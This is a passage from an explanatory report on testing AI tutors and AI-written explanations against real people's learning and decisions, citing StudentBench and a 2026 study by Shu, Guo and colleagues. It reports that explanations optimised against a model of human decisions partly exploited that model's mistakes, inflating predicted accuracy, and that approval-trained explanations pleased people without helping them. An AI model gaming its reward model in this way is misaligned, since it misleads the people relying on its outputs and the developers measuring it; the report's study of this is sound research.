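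StudentBench offers a practical way to check whether a tutor trained on simulated students also teaches people better. Northcutt and colleagues gave people a 27-question test, five minutes to review their mistakes, a session with a tutor, and then another 27-question test on the same concepts. A developer could use this procedure to compare versions of a tutor from before and after training. If simulated students improved much more with the trained version than with the untrained one, but human students did not, the training had mostly taught the tutor to suit the simulation.

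### Explanations trained on people's decisions

Developers can also replace the simulated student with a model of how people respond to explanations. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, where the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The explanations were short lists of things to look for, such as informal phrases or neatly balanced sentences, and didn't include a verdict.

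The researchers first collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 people who had read such explanations. They trained a model on these judgments to predict how likely a person is to judge a post correctly after reading a given explanation. They then rewarded a language model for writing explanations with a high predicted chance of success.

For comparison, they trained explanations on approval, using 18,891 choices by people who had seen two explanations and picked the one they preferred. They also trained some on judgments by an AI model standing in for people. Finally, 1,277 people judged new posts, each with one type of explanation or none:

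| Explanations | All posts | Posts by AI | Posts by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 45.4% | 55.0% |
| From an untrained model | 51.2% | 42.4% | 59.9% |
| Trained on approval | 54.0% | 44.9% | 62.9% |
| Trained on an AI's judgments | 55.2% | 48.3% | 61.9% |
| Trained on people's judgments | 63.8% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

People preferred the explanations produced by training on approval to those from leading AI models 62.2% of the time. But people who used them judged only 54.0% of posts correctly, almost ten percentage points fewer than people whose explanations came from training on human decisions. The approval group was fairly small, with 97 people, and the conditions didn't all run at the same time. Even so, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

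The AI's judgments were a poor substitute for people's because the AI was too good at the task. With the original explanations, it judged 76.4% of posts correctly, while people judged 51.3% correctly. Like a simulated student that learns too easily, it succeeded with explanations that didn't help people.

The model of human decisions also became less accurate once the researchers had trained explanations to raise its predictions. It predicted that people would judge 71.2% of posts correctly with those explanations, but they judged 63.7% correctly, before any statistical adjustment. For the other three types of trained explanation, its predictions were accurate or too low. Shu and colleagues emphasise that its average error was small. But it overestimated people's accuracy only where training had rewarded high predictions, as one would expect if some of the explanations exploited the model's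 mistakes. This resembles score inflation, and the researchers could measure it because they tested people afterwards.

The experiment shows that training on human responses can improve people's decisions, but it doesn't show that people understood AI writing any better, because the explanation stayed on the screen while they decided. The explanation may also have indirectly told them which answer to choose, which is the problem that leakage-adjusted scoring tries to deal with. People correctly identified AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the explanation pointed to features that suggest AI, but 37.3% of the time when it pointed to features that suggest a human author.

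People's accuracy also showed no clear improvement as they judged more posts, so there is little sign that they were learning the skill.
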